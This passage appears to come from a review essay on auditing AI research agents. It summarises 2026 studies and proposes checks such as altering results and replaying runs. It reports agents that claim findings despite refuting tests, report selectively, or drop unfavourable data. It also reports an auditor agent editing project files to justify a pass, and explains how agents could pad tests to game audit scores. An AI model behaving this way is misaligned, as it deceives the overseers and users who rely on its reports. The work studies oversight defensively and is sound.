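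The choice of model still matters, since Claude revised its beliefs after a refutation about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B did with the same scaffold.

### Checking interpretability research against its code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) audited interpretability research with an agent called MechEvalAgent. It reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and checks whether the findings hold for new inputs or models. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by an AI agent and ten by people. Half of the AI agent's projects were replications of published work.

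One replication concerned the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The agent reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit it found retained −4.2 percent of the model's original performance. In another project, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. In both cases, the agent ran a test that could refute its claim, then reported the claim despite the result.

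MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that they missed. In one project, the research agent calculated a score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert didn't notice. The count of 51 may be inflated, because MechEvalAgent recorded a problem if any of three runs reported it, while only one expert reviewed each project. However, the experts rated its findings above 4.7 out of 5 when they read them afterwards.

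On individual checklist items, MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80 percent of the time. Agreement fell to about 45 percent on average for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code. These versions failed too many items. Part of that drop is hard to avoid, since an evaluator that can't run an experiment has little basis for passing it.

The auditor was also biased. In early runs, it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass or played down negative evidence. Anyone who uses an agent as an auditor should therefore give it a read-only copy of the trajectory.

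### Selective reporting and repeated attempts

Logs also help detect selective reporting. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for it, accuracy rose from 53.5 percent with the paper alone to 70 percent with the logs and code. The model caught 67 percent of real cases, up from 32 percent, and still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the projects without selective reporting.

Half of the projects in that test contained the fault. If only one trajectory in ten contained it, an auditor with the logs would flag about 31 in every 100, and only 7 of those would have the fault. A flag is therefore a reason to read the trajectory, but isn't enough to conclude that the fault is there.

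An agent can try many analyses and choose one that supports its prior belief, even when its report has no obvious fault. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in each agent's instructions stated a prior belief, and all the agents received the same request to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

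In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over later rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. When two agents got almost the same negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that it reflected differences between countries and proposed adjusting for them. The adjustment was defensible, but the agent proposed it after seeing a result it hadn't expected.

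The researchers repeated the immigration study after shuffling the data to remove any real relationship. The two groups still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008 compared with 0.020 on the real data. A consistent gap in shuffled data could only have come from the agents' choices.

Reviewers who read summaries of the final analyses found little of this. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The bias was visible only in the record of what the agents had tried.

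*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to look for defensible analyses that supported a hypothesis about immigration. The agents' estimates barely moved, but one agent, Claude Code, changed its verdict on the hypothesis. An auditor who checked only the choice of analyses would have missed this. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent in commercial use sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable results when users wanted a positive finding. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests and proposals.

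An interpretability agent can similarly change the prompts, the metric or the activation level that counts as a response until its label passes.

### Stated reasons

Most of these audits rely on what the agent wrote. If an agent says it generated an image of a horse to test whether a unit responds to all mammals, the auditor will probably count the horse as a negative test of "dogs". But the agent may have chosen the horse for another reason, or for no reason it could state.

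There is good evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), other studies suggest that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

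Written reasoning can also determine what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models a task in which a file was either locked or unlocked, then swapped the reasoning written for the two versions. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the unlocked file in 45, so the text mattered far more than the state of the file. The text may still omit some influences on the choice. If an agent writes "I will test a horse" and then tests a horse, it has followed its reasoning, but the auditor still doesn't know why it wrote "horse".

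*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash return only summaries of their reasoning, so counts of what those models considered are lower bounds. Stated reasons can also mislead an auditor. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that language models judging an agent may change their verdict when only the agent's written reasoning changes. An auditor should therefore score the inputs and results before reading the agent's explanation of them.

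*Position* (2026) describes testing a stated reason by changing the factor that the model called decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the reef agent says it generated an image of a blue wall to find out whether the unit responds to blue images. The auditor could rerun the agent with an extra result, in which the unit didn't respond to a picture of a blue sky. If the agent still generates the blue wall, its stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

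### Scores that an agent can learn to raise

Developers may be tempted to train agents on the scores that auditors use. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that research agents adapt to repeated feedback from an evaluator, and agents can very easily improve some scores without learning anything.

The reef agent ran three positive tests and no negative ones. If it then generated three red cars, its positive share would fall from 100 to 50 percent, and it would look much more willing to challenge its label. But no hypothesis predicted a response to a red car, so the agent would learn nothing. Its information ratio would fall from 0.29 to 0.15, because it would have missed three more chances to separate the two remaining hypotheses. *RIDAR* (2026), a system that monitors research agents as they run, defines a violation as "any behavior that widens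 the gap between apparent success and actual validity", which would cover padding a run with uninformative tests like these.

The information ratio is harder to inflate, but an agent that writes its own list of rival hypotheses can still inflate it. It could add the hypothesis that the unit responds to any colourful picture, give it a probability of 0.5, and test a red car. The calculated expected gain from that test would be 1 bit. Using the auditor's list prevents this, provided the agent can't learn what the auditor usually puts on it.

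### Changing the run

An auditor can change something in the run and see how the agent's behavior changes, rather than rely on the agent's stated reasons. Researchers have tried most of these checks on other kinds of agent, but they would suit interpretability agents well because the experiments are easy to repeat.

One way to audit a system without interpreting its reasons is to alter results and see whether its choices change. Luo and colleagues used this method to check whether two automated research systems were using test scores to choose which experiment to pursue or report, which they should not do. They took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's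 rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

Haklay and colleagues' noise test altered all the results at once. Altering one result at a time would show which experiments affected the label. For the reef agent, the auditor could falsely tell the agent that the unit did not activate for the murky green water. The probability of "underwater scenes" should fall from 0.40 to 0, whereas the true result would raise it to 0.57. If the agent reports "underwater scenes" either way, the test made no difference to its conclusion.

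The auditor also needs to make some changes that should not affect the label, because models can change their answers too readily. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose a candidate who had priority, then withdrew the priority, so that the choice depended on scores. When a different candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1 percent of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, they kept that candidate only 46.7 percent of the time, or 74.5 percent if they were allowed to reason briefly. An agent that drops its label whenever a result is withdrawn would therefore do well in an audit that rewarded only revision. Withdrawing the second reef picture, which provided no information, would be a good control.

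Another check is to plant a false first hypothesis. The auditor could give several agents the same exemplars, start half of them with "coral reefs" and half with "blue images", and see whether they end up with the same label. The widening gap that Miao and colleagues observed suggests some would not. Xiao and Yu's search experiment used a similar method, but an agent may accept a user's suggestion out of deference. The auditor could reduce that problem by writing the false hypothesis into the agent's own earlier notes.

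Ríos-García and colleagues reran agents from a midpoint by replaying the opening steps of earlier runs, including the tool calls, and letting the agent continue as if the steps were its own. In the tasks of identifying molecules or ions, replaying one or two steps from a successful run hardly helped, while replaying almost all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12 percent or less. In a machine-learning task, the success rate stayed at 40 percent or more after the same kind of replay from a failed run.

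The researchers think the mistaken reasoning anchored the agents, which is plausible. But the ion task allowed only a limited amount of sample, and the software actually reran the failed run's experiments, so an agent could have started with little sample left as well as the mistaken reasoning.

A cleaner version would keep the experiments and results and replace only the written hypothesis, much as *Computation, Not Memory* swapped reasoning. The auditor could stop the reef agent after its first picture and change "underwater scenes" to "blue images" in its notes. If the agent next generates a reef under the first hypothesis and a blue wall under the second, the written hypothesis affects which tests it chooses. If it nearly always chooses a positive test of whatever the auditor wrote, it has a habit of positive testing, regardless of the reasons it gives.

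One rerun of each version would prove little, because the same agent can make different choices each time. With 20 reruns of each, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance.
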